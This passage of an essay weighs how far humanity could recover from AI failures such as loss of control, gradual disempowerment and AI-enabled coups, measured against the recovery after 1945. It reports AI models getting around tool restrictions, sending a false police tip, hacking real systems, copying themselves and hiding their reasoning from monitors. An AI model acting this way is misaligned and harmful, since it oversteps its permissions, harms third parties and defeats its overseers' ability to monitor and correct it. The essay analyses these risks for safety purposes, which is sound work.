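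Defenders of the anthropic shadow reply that survivors were bound to find themselves in a world that survived, so they should not treat their survival as evidence about the risk. But a prisoner who lives through a firing squad has excellent reason to suspect that the marksmen never meant to hit, even though only a living prisoner could wonder about it. The firing squad objection seems strong for people who were already alive when the risk began. The case of ancient asteroid impacts, which came before there were any people, is harder and remains disputed.

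Whoever is right, the effect is limited here because it applies only to disasters that leave few or no observers. Survivors of a nuclear war that killed five billion people could still record it, and people living under a permanent tyranny would know about it. The absence of nuclear war and worldwide tyranny from the record therefore counts as evidence, but only weak evidence because the sample is so small.

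### If the Axis had won

The Second World War could also have done permanent harm if Germany and its allies had won and imposed an order that nobody could later remove, even without a nuclear war. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as endurable, so the question is whether such a regime could have lasted far longer.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes lost control largely because new leaders, encouraged by the example of richer, freer countries, abandoned their predecessors' beliefs. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no such example. A victorious Germany might also have had time to build nuclear weapons, raise generations on its own propaganda and kill anyone likely to organize resistance. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a world totalitarian government arising in the next thousand years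 and lasting for a thousand more.

The case against is stronger for a regime with 1940s technology. Germany would have had to defeat the United States, which lay across an ocean, had a much larger economy and had atomic bombs by the summer of 1945. Even if Germany and Japan had won together, they would have been rivals with little reason to trust each other. Hitler had also not solved the problem of succession. He named Hermann Göring as his successor in 1941, expelled him from the party in April 1945 and replaced him with an admiral a few days before the regime collapsed.

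Spain is the closest test. Francisco Franco won a civil war with German and Italian help, stayed out of the world war and ruled until his death in 1975. Less than two years later, Spaniards voted in free elections. But Franco's Spain was surrounded by prosperous democracies that many Spaniards wanted to join, which fits Caplan's account. A German-ruled Europe would have had no such neighbours. On balance, it seems quite possible that Germany would have dominated Europe for decades, but much less likely that a worldwide order would have lasted for centuries.

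A shorter regime could still have done irreversible harm to the peoples it ruled. In 1941 and 1942 German officials drew up *Generalplan Ost*, a plan to remove tens of millions of Poles, Ukrainians, Russians and others from Eastern Europe by expulsion, starvation and murder, and to settle Germans in their place. They expected it to take about 25 to 30 years, less than the 36 years that Franco's regime lasted.

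## Sorting AI failures by whether people could recover from them

Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union recovered under six conditions: many survivors, surviving knowledge, usable equipment and land, an end to the destruction, an authority that wanted recovery or at least didn't prevent it, and an undamaged outside world. The more of these conditions an AI failure would leave in place, the more comparable it is with 1945.

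The definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers cases where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) divides cases mainly by which of these two descriptions applies. People can still plan to regain control and rebuild if doing so is extremely costly, but if it is impossible, they can only try to prevent the loss of control beforehand. He expects the impossible cases to be locked in indefinitely but to vary in severity, and not all to end in extinction.

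The distinction is hard to apply while a failure is under way. A year into a loss of control, people would know that every attempt to end it had failed so far, but not whether every later attempt would fail too. Calling a failure "impossible" to recover from is therefore a prediction, as is calling it "locked in". Gruetzemacher argues that better preparation can turn a case where recovery is impossible into one where it is extremely costly.

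Some definitions of loss of control are looser. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) requires only that a system's operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes, even if somebody else could. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 also counts systems that disobey instructions or go beyond their intended scope. Loss of control as the bill defines it has happened many times and people have recovered from it, but it has never happened under the stricter definition.

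### Six kinds of failure

The table checks six kinds of failure against the six conditions. Loss of control that is never reversed has two rows, because people might or might not survive it. The entries are rough judgments about a severe case of each kind.

| Failure | Many survivors | Surviving knowledge | Usable equipment and land | End to the destruction | Authority that wants recovery | Undamaged outside world | Recoverable? |
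|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by people using AI | Probably | Yes | Mostly | If the attackers can be stopped | Yes | Uncertain | Probably |
| Accident in vital systems | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Very probably |
| Loss of control, reversed at great cost | Probably | Mostly | Damaged | Probably, but hard to confirm | Yes | Uncertain | Probably, but slowly |
| Loss of control, never reversed, people survive | Yes | At first | Yes, but outside human control | Uncertain | No | No | No |
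| Loss of control, never reversed, extinction | No | No one to use it | No one to use it | Too late | No | No | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | Fades | Yes | Nothing visible to end | Weakens | Probably not | Early on, yes; later, perhaps not |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | Only if rivals survive | Depends on rivals and on how long the group lasts |

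Apart from extinction, the failures that look hardest to recover from leave people, knowledge and equipment fairly intact, but not the authority and outside help that recovery needs. Ranking failures by deaths and ruined factories, which observers counted in 1945, would therefore put several of them in the wrong order.

### Attacks and accidents

People might use AI to design a pathogen or to break into the computers that run a power grid. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. An engineered pandemic could kill more people than either world war. But the survivors would still govern themselves and want to recover, so the historical comparison works fairly well here, at least for death tolls that have a precedent.

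Its weak point is that the attacks might not stop. Nobody bombed Germany or Japan after they surrendered, but people cannot withdraw a published AI model or a recipe for a pathogen, and new attackers could keep using either one. In the model economy used earlier, attacks that destroyed an extra 15% of capital every year would eventually hold output at 50 instead of 100 for as long as they continued.

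Accidents are easier to recover from. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The company withdrew the update within 90 minutes. Technicians had to repair many machines by hand, but they faced no adversary, and nearly all the affected computers were working again in about ten days. This was an ordinary software fault, but an AI accident could spread in the same way because organizations in many countries depend on the same few products.

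A failure that cut off electricity, water and food deliveries for months would be far worse. Germany's cities could not have waited years for food, and a modern city stores less of it than people tend to assume. Even so, an accident leaves skilled people with equipment they can fix and strong reasons to do so, which is close to the case Mill described in 1848.

### Loss of control that people reverse

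In this case people regain control by definition, but they might have to switch off systems that by then do much of the world's work. The growth model gives a rough estimate of how much output they would lose. If AI doubles an economy's efficiency, output rises from 100 to 200 at once and eventually to about 283, because a richer society can afford more capital. If people then switch the AI off, output drops to about 141 and drifts back towards 100.

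So they would lose all the gains from AI, but they would not end up poorer than before it. That is a failure to recover to trend, which is mild by Bostrom's or Ord's standards. The calculation assumes that people can still do the work as well as they did before AI. If they have scrapped the old equipment and forgotten the old skills, output could fall well below 100.

People might also be unsure that they had won. In 1945 governments surrendered and foreign armies occupied their territory, so it was clear that the war was over. After a loss of control over an AI system, engineers would have to work out whether any part of it was still running. That is more like the end of a civil war, when people can't be sure that the peace will last. Firms that expect another shutdown have little reason to rebuild, so recovery could be slow even if the system never came back.

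### What is new compared with 1945

During the war, Allied bombers repeatedly attacked German fuel plants as workers repaired them. Those attacks ended when Germany surrendered. An AI system that people had failed to stop might keep interfering with repairs for as long as it ran, and it would not have to destroy much. Germany's intact factories had stood idle largely because the railways could not move coal. An AI system that found such bottlenecks and kept them blocked could hold back an economy with little effort.

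The damage might also reach every country at once, leaving none able to send food as others did to West Germany. Computer networks connect nearly all countries, and many of them use AI from the same few companies. But some places would be less exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Places that rely little on AI might escape the damage and help the rest recover, if they could manage without imported fuel, fertilizer and medicine.

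The third difference is that people can't simply outlive the problem. Franco's regime ended within two years of his death, but software doesn't age or tire, and a copy is as good as the original. Suppose a system has made 100 copies of itself, and searchers have a 99% chance of finding each one. The chance that they miss at least one is 63%. With 1,000 copies it is over 99.99%. (This treats the searches as independent. A good method of detection might find all the copies, and a bad one might miss them all.)

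But a hidden copy is harmless until it runs, and running a large AI model takes specialized chips and a lot of electricity. The 2026 report found in February that models could not yet reliably complete key steps in replicating themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. In at least one laboratory study, however, a model took the opportunity to copy files to new servers. The researchers had presented these files as the model's own code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The report added that related abilities, such as software engineering and hacking, were still improving, so these findings may already be out of date.

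Hardware also wears out, so an AI system that took control before robots could run mines, chip factories and power stations would still need people to keep it going. Those people could refuse to work, or work badly, as workers under occupation often did. A premature takeover might therefore be recoverable even if nobody could defeat the system directly. This argument is good for the near future, but it gets weaker as robots improve.

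### Loss of control that nobody reverses

Humans could not recover from extinction. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) examines how AI might cause it through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. The report finds that killing everyone by any of these routes would be extremely difficult, because people are numerous, adaptable and widely scattered, but it could not rule out the possibility. An AI system would need, among other things, to keep running without human maintainers. An AI's dependence on people, which could end a premature takeover, therefore also makes early extinction less likely.

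If people survived, many of the material conditions for recovery could remain. There might be eight billion people with undamaged cities and farms, and output might even be growing. But they would have no authority able to change course, and no outside country could overrule the AI system as the Allies overruled the German government. None of the five yardsticks of economic recovery would measure this loss of control.

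Whether this outcome would be a catastrophe depends partly on how the system treated people. Someone who cares mainly about comfort might not mind it if machines kept everyone healthy and well fed. But it seems right to classify even the gentler versions as irrecoverable, because people could not overrule the system if it began to treat them worse.

It is doubtful that an AI system would hold power permanently. The longest-lasting human governments have survived for centuries, and nobody has watched an AI system run anything for even a decade. It is reasonable to think a well-defended system could outlast any human regime, but much harder to show that it would last for millions of years.

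### Gradual disempowerment

The 2026 report distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from a "passive" kind, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer make the decisions. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described how the passive kind could happen in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because these systems need people to function. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, emigrate or rebel. Ideas and customs spread only if people choose to pass them on. Laws and elections also protect people's interests, but they work better when those in power need people's cooperation.

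AI could weaken this dependence step by step:

1. A firm replaces workers with AI because it is cheaper or better, and competitors have to follow or lose business.
2. Wages become a smaller share of income, so ordinary consumers have less influence on what firms produce.
3. Governments collect more of their revenue from automated firms, and use AI for administration, policing and defence. They lose less if citizens withdraw their cooperation.
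4. AI produces more of the news, entertainment and advice that shape what people want and believe.
5. These changes reinforce one another. Firms that profit from automation can pay for lobbying, for example, and governments that depend on those firms have less reason to restrain them.

This loss of influence can happen without any AI system seeking power, and each step can look sensible to the people taking it. A country that held back could fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that the loss could become effectively irreversible.

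Gruetzemacher instead puts gradual disempowerment among the extremely costly cases. Yet he describes people losing their survival skills, losing control of infrastructure or being unable to agree to shut the systems off. If all three happened, it is hard to see how people would recover. The two classifications probably describe different stages of disempowerment. Early on, a government could tax automated firms, keep people in key posts and reverse a bad policy at the next election. After two generations, it might lack both the skills and the power to do these things.

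Recovery is easier while some people still remember how to do the work, so there is a rough deadline. If AI took over an occupation in 2030, the youngest people trained to do it might be 25, and by 2070 they would be 65. After that, people would have to relearn the work from records or from the AI they were trying to stop relying on.

There are good reasons to doubt that things would go that far. People would still own firms and have votes, and they could use AI to spot unwelcome changes and organize against them. Oil-rich states offer a partial test, because a government with oil revenue depends less on its taxpayers. Many such governments are autocratic, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can apparently survive when citizens lose some of their leverage. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers,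 so it has faced only a small part of the change that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The speed of AI adoption also affects whether people could recover. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would take decades to transform the economy, because organizations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time for corrections. The 2026 report cites evidence that Americans have taken up AI faster than they took up the internet. But those figures count people who use AI, and someone who asks a chatbot for advice has not handed over a decision. How quickly governments and firms hand over decisions matters more for recovery, and there is much less evidence about that.

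### Seizure of power by a small group

Rulers and plotters have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take over the government. The army, the security service and the interior ministry were nominally on their side, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this safeguard by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. They worried about three developments. The head of a state or company could deploy AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into a system that others then adopted, perhaps throughout an army. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI much better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.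 If their lead were large enough, they would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning they could disempower everyone else if they tried.

A seizure of power might kill very few people and leave the economy intact. But it would remove the authority that wants political recovery, since the new rulers might want to restore output but not to give up power. In one country, the result could be a familiar kind of dictatorship, and dictatorships have often ended through war, foreign pressure, economic failure or the ruler's death.

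AI could close off several of those ways out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that an institution run by AI could last for millions of years. It could store its goals digitally, with many copies and error correction, so that they did not change by accident. It could also check new AI systems against preserved older ones before trusting them with power, which would solve the problem of succession that Hitler never solved. But they added that the institution would need the support of most of the world's economic and military powers when it was set up, as well as the means to defend itself.

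That condition is a weak point in the case for lock-in. Several companies and countries have advanced AI, so a group that seized one of them would need a lead large and long enough to overcome the others. Franco's Spain shows how much neighbours can matter even when they do not invade. But the other countries might also be ruled by small groups with loyal AI, and governments that fear each other sometimes help each other stay in power.

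Storing a goal perfectly doesn't settle how to apply it, either. People have read the same constitutions and scriptures in very different ways as circumstances changed. Consulting an old AI system would help, but the system might judge badly in a world very different from the one it was trained for.

The rulers would also have to control their own AI. If they couldn't, the seizure of power might turn into a loss of control, and they would be among its victims. Methods that make AI reliably obedient would therefore reduce the risk of losing control but make seizing power more practical, unless developers also taught their systems to refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommended. Seizing power in a single country looks much easier than locking in a world order, and people could probably recover from a seizure that didn't lead to such a lock-in.

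### How AI could help people rebuild

AI could speed up recovery from some of these disasters. In the growth model, saving can replace lost machines but not lost workers. If AI and robots could do most of the work, investment could make up for lost workers too. Total output might then recover long before the population did.

AI could also preserve the kind of practical knowledge that much of Eastern Europe lost in the 1940s. A model that runs on a single computer could explain how to repair a pump or restart a chemical plant and, unlike a manual, answer questions. Survivors would need electricity and working chips, but far less of both than the largest models require.

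So after attacks and accidents in which AI remains trustworthy, people might recover faster than the 1945 record suggests. AI's help would be least available after a loss of control, when people would have just switched off their AI systems or would be afraid to use them. But an economy that can recover without the workers it lost can also do without the survivors, and in Kulveit and colleagues' account, the need for people's work protects them. Output would then be an even worse guide to whether people themselves had recovered.

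### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

Every AI failure so far has been small enough for people to correct. In October, Anthropic described several involving its Claude models in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

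The form was for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms in general. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched "the description", though the page didn't describe the killer.

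Claude sent the false tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was sent, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The harm was small because of a spam filter, not because anyone was monitoring the model. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, so they did not investigate it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

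Anthropic then began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company also cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

Some more serious cases took longer to find. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some relevant transcripts, which turned up in August and contained a fourth case from January, so Anthropic found that case at least six months after it happened. The company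 then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

These cases show that a developer can find unwanted behaviour, report it and try to correct it. They are weak evidence about recovery from anything larger, because all six recovery conditions held throughout. Detection was also relatively easy because, as Anthropic found in the four cybersecurity cases, Claude stayed on its assigned task, never coordinated with other agents and never tried to hide the evidence. But the configuration error doesn't fully explain Claude's actions. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm.

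The detection times are a warning even though the harm was slight. Anthropic had complete records of what its models did, yet finding the problems took between two and eight months, and the figures exclude any cases that nobody has found. If a future system could copy itself and its number of copies doubled every week, one copy would become more than a thousand in the 72 days that the false tip went unnoticed.

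## Judging the claim that AI allows no second try

So far, people have dealt with AI failures by trial and error. Developers notice a problem and try to fix it, as Anthropic did after the false homicide tip. Some researchers think this method will stop working with a powerful enough AI system, because one serious mistake would leave nobody able to correct it.

The idea is older than today's AI. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that people cannot approach existential risks by trial and error, so they would have to foresee the danger and act before they had proof. His earliest man-made example was the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, which some physicists had worried might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk for anyone who could not yet rule it out. The physicists went ahead because they had calculated that it would not happen.

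Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the AI version its usual name, the "first critical try", meaning roughly the first time people run a system able to kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that people would have to succeed on that try at alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what people want. He did not claim that any difficulty on the list was impossible for human scientists to overcome with 100 years and unlimited retries.

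### Two Mars probes and the Maginot Line

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (May 2026) broke the claim into parts, including inaccessibility, novelty and ruin, and illustrated them with engineering and military failures. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.)

Inaccessibility means that nobody can reach a machine to repair it. The engineers who built Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976, knew this, so they designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which disabled the radio link they needed to correct the mistake, and nobody regained contact with the lander.

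NASA had planned for the lander to work for 90 days and it worked for more than six years, so the example is less bleak than it sounds. But the parallel with AI is fair. Developers correct an AI system by retraining it or switching it off. If a system could prevent both, they could not correct it even if its computers were in the next room.

Novelty means the real attempt differs from every test. NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no ground test could exactly reproduce 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

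Ruin is a failure that takes away whatever one would need to try again. After the First World War, France built the Maginot Line, a very expensive system of forts that was strongest along the German border. French commanders thought an army would take at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the wooded Ardennes, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through faster than that, and France signed an armistice six weeks after the invasion began.

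French soldiers had many chances to win individual fights, but France had only one chance to win the campaign. When people point out that developers can correct most AI errors, Yudkowsky uses this example to reply that a project can survive hundreds of small mistakes and still be ruined by one big one.

### What saved France

France never got a second try at the campaign of 1940, but it did regain its independence. After France's defeat, Britain was still fighting and the United States had not yet entered the war. In 1944 their armies, with Canadian, French and other troops, drove the Germans out. By Harrison's figures, French output per head passed its 1938 level in 1949, five years before Germany's did. The recovery came too late for most of the roughly 75,000 Jews deported from France, of whom only a few thousand survived.

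France's ruin was limited to France, and people outside the country reversed it. NASA also got another try at Mars, with a new probe that carried copies of most of Mars Observer's instruments and arrived in 1997. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a failed space probe, unlike the AI failure he describes, leaves the rest of humanity unharmed. His examples are good evidence that careful, well-funded people fail at things they can try only once. But somebody was left to try again in every example, so they can't show that an AI failure would leave nobody.

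Recovery after 1945 depended partly on an undamaged outside world, and it is hard to say what would take its place after a global AI failure. Countries that use little AI probably could not do much against a hostile system that had already defeated the strongest countries.

Other AI systems might help people resist one that had gone wrong, as Britain and the United States helped France. Yudkowsky thinks that if nobody knew how to align any superintelligent systems, those systems would do better by making a deal with each other than by protecting people. But that condition may well not hold. If developers aligned some systems and not others, the aligned ones could be real allies. Yudkowsky adds that relying on such allies still doesn't create a second try, because if the plan fails, nobody is left to try another.

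The remaining possibility is whatever people have prepared in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the case for building backups, alternative communications and ways of working without AI before any crisis. It separates the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of civilization, which can be called p, from the chance that humanity then avoids a permanent loss, which can be called q. The overall chance of permanent loss is:

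p × (1 − q)

If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and humanity would have a 50% chance of recovering from it, the risk of a catastrophe without recovery is 5%. Halving the chance of catastrophe lowers that risk to 2.5%, and so does raising the chance of recovery to 75%. Where recovery is possible, preparing for it can therefore reduce the risk as much as prevention does. Recovery from extinction is impossible, so preparing for the aftermath can't reduce that risk.

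### How much people can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, who had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, replied to *AGI Ruin* in 2022. He agreed that there would be a critical try, but accused Yudkowsky of going from that to the much stronger claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can, for example, study deception in systems too weak to do much harm with it. Christiano thought the lack of a second try was a bigger problem for institutions than for science, because nothing forces a developer to solve alignment before building a more powerful system.

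Another alignment researcher, Sam Marks, restated this view in the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay. Marks wrote that each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that this chance depends heavily on what people did with weaker AI beforehand. They could use weaker systems to test methods of control, strengthen the world's defences and do much of the safety research. This would go on for a limited number of rounds, until either a catastrophe happened or people could hand the problem over to AI systems that would deal with it properly.

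A made-up example shows how much preparation could matter. If there are ten rounds and each has a 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40%. If preparation cuts the chance in each round to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 10%.

Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from earlier work. But he wrote of Mars Observer that "humanity had not learned enough", and he thinks the same will be true of AI. People can safely experiment only on AI that can't kill them, and then have to apply the results to AI that can. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to test whether they can be trusted with a billion. A sensible thief would repay the ten dollars to get the billion. Similarly, an AI system that understood its position might behave well while it was weak.

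Both sides therefore accept that there will be a critical try and that earlier experience will help. They disagree about how much of that experience will carry over, and nobody has measured this. The historical examples don't settle the question, because Mars Observer failed despite decades of spaceflight, while astronauts landed on the Moon at the first attempt.

In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treated "first" and "critical" as matters of degree. If ten identical capsules have carried astronauts safely to a space station, the eleventh flight is still critical for the people aboard, but it is hardly a first try. Developers can make a try less of a "first" by testing AI in very realistic conditions and keeping it from recognizing the tests. They can make it less "critical" by adding monitoring and backups, so that a failure does less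 harm.

But Kokotajlo doubts that they will. He expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next. Even with only two independent tries, each with a one-in-three chance of failure, there is a 56% chance that at least one fails. He put the chance of failure at 80 or 90% if companies keep racing each other, but admitted that he had no good way to calculate it.

Recent evidence about whether AI behaves honestly under observation is mixed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it to satisfy monitors. That makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. But Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in the four cybersecurity cases it investigated. That supports Christiano's point, since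 the company learned about a dangerous tendency from failures that did limited harm.

### When AI would have a decisive advantage

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether a first critical try has to happen at all. He starts *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) with the example of a bottle of water. Taking a sip is a critical try, because the water might contain a deadly poison and the drinker could not learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. The lack of a second try is frightening only if there is a reasonable chance that the first will fail.

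Carlsmith then connects the critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, which here means that AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Until AI has this advantage, people are safe whatever it wants, but afterward they are safe only if it chooses not to use it. They might not notice when AI gains it. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What AI could do | What disaster would require | Can people prevent AI from gaining it? |
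|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system could take over without help from other AI | That system tries | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
| Coordination | Several systems could take over by working together | All of them try, and coordinate | Harder, because people may need AI to keep other AI in check |
| Short-term correlation | Several systems could disempower people by seeking power separately at around the same time | They all do so within a short period | Harder still, because blocking communication between them isn't enough |
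| Long-term correlation | The same, but spread over a longer period | They all do so within that longer period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to deal with each case |

The risk depends heavily on whether AI systems have an advantage that would let any one of them seize power alone, or only all of them together. Suppose there are ten systems, and each independently has a 10% chance of trying. If any of them could succeed alone, the chance that at least one tries is 65%. If all ten had to try, the chance that they all do is one in ten billion.

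They might not choose independently, though. If they were copies of the same model, they might all try in the same circumstances, and the chance of all ten trying could be as high as 10%. Carlsmith also points out that a war or natural disaster could give many systems an opportunity at once. One system's attempt could prompt others to join, even if they had never communicated.

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI system could ever take over. This would help preserve something like the outside world that rescued France, since someone would always be strong enough to resist a system that went wrong. But the resistance might increasingly consist of other AI systems. A company might need AI to detect attacks by AI, and an army might need it to fight another army's AI. Preventing any one system from taking over alone could then leave a group of systems able to take over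 together. He finds this hard to avoid if AI development continues without slowing, but suggests that relying on people and simpler tools, and limiting communication between AI systems, could delay it.

### Slow adoption and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would give an untested AI system enough power to cause a catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction too literally, it might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system has to do well at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, so people should discover its faults while the stakes are low.

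Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is the self-driving car industry. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped decide which companies succeeded. They admit that social media turned out differently, because it is much harder to prove that a product caused harm there.

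They know that an AI system might behave well in order to gain power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining a system's internal workings and using other AI to catch it. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements all but ruled out an impact. The comparison supports doing more research better than it supports relaxing in the meantime, and AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to giving such risks a low priority. Astronomers could also measure the asteroid's path from a safe distance, whereas developers learn about stronger AI partly by building it.

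Narayanan and Kapoor propose building resilience, the ability to absorb harm and keep functioning, rather than trying to predict disasters. They want early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reporting and better defences against known dangers. They prefer this to restricting powerful AI to a few organizations, because one theft or leak could undo that restriction. But they acknowledge that releasing models openly, while it would help defenders everywhere, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one were ever built.

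Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) later conceded in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that slow adoption doesn't protect people from attackers, who can use a new ability at once. They also conceded that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk, and that the transition to AI would not be smooth by default. They found that governments had done little to build resilience, which needs money and cooperation between many agencies.

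Slow adoption also gives little protection against a failure inside an AI company. In August 2026 Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model it called Model 2, but its staff were already using it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Developers may give a model access to code and computing power long before a hospital or bank would consider using it. If a system first gained a decisive advantage inside the company, customers' caution would come too late to prevent it.

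Resilience is more useful here, because it can help wherever a failure starts. Gruetzemacher proposes physical switches that let people shut off power quickly, and hardware that stops autonomous machines from acting without authorization. He also wants more secure supplies of food and medicine. Secure supplies would save lives during a shutdown and make officials more willing to order one. An official who expects millions to starve if the power goes off will probably wait too long to cut it. West Germans could count on imported food, but in a worldwide shutdown people would have to live on whatever they had stored or could produce locally.

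Gruetzemacher explains that after shutting a system down, people would also have to find and remove any dormant copies before turning everything back on, or they would face the same problem again. He expects good preparations to deter AI systems from attempting a takeover, because success would be less certain. That seems reasonable for a system that compares risks and benefits, but nobody knows whether a dangerous system would estimate them correctly.

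### Waiting for a Chernobyl

Some people hope that a limited disaster will frighten governments into acting before a worse one. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the head of one leading AI company expected no effective government intervention until a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The company head saw this as the best case. The alternative was that governments would not intervene and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible, catastrophe would follow.

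Chernobyl gives some support to this view. A reactor of the same type had partly melted down near Leningrad in 1975, and tests in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. Soviet officials did not fix the design after either warning. They modified the remaining reactors only after the explosion in April 1986, and within five months of it governments had agreed on a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents.

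Governments can also draw the wrong lesson from a warning. The First World War killed far more people than Chernobyl, and France took it very seriously. It then built forts that would have served it well in that war. According to Yudkowsky, French commanders also ignored war-game results suggesting that Germany might attack through the Ardennes. Governments could make a similar mistake with AI. After an attack with an engineered pathogen, for example, they might restrict the most powerful AI to a few trusted organizations. That could prevent a similar attack but also make it easier for one of those organizations to seize power.

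The limited disaster also might not come first. If nine out of ten serious AI disasters were limited, the first would have a 10% chance of being irrecoverable. If governments needed two warnings before they acted, there would be a 19% chance that at least one of the first two disasters was irrecoverable. And a warning is useful only if enough time remains to act on it. Russell thinks the critical moment comes when solving the problem of control would take longer than the time left before people lose control. He said most of the people he talks to think this moment has already passed.

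### How companies responded to warnings in 2026

The incidents of mid-2026 were much smaller than Chernobyl, but they were serious enough to test whether AI companies slow down when something goes wrong. During testing, OpenAI's agents hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Among other things, the models tried to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project.

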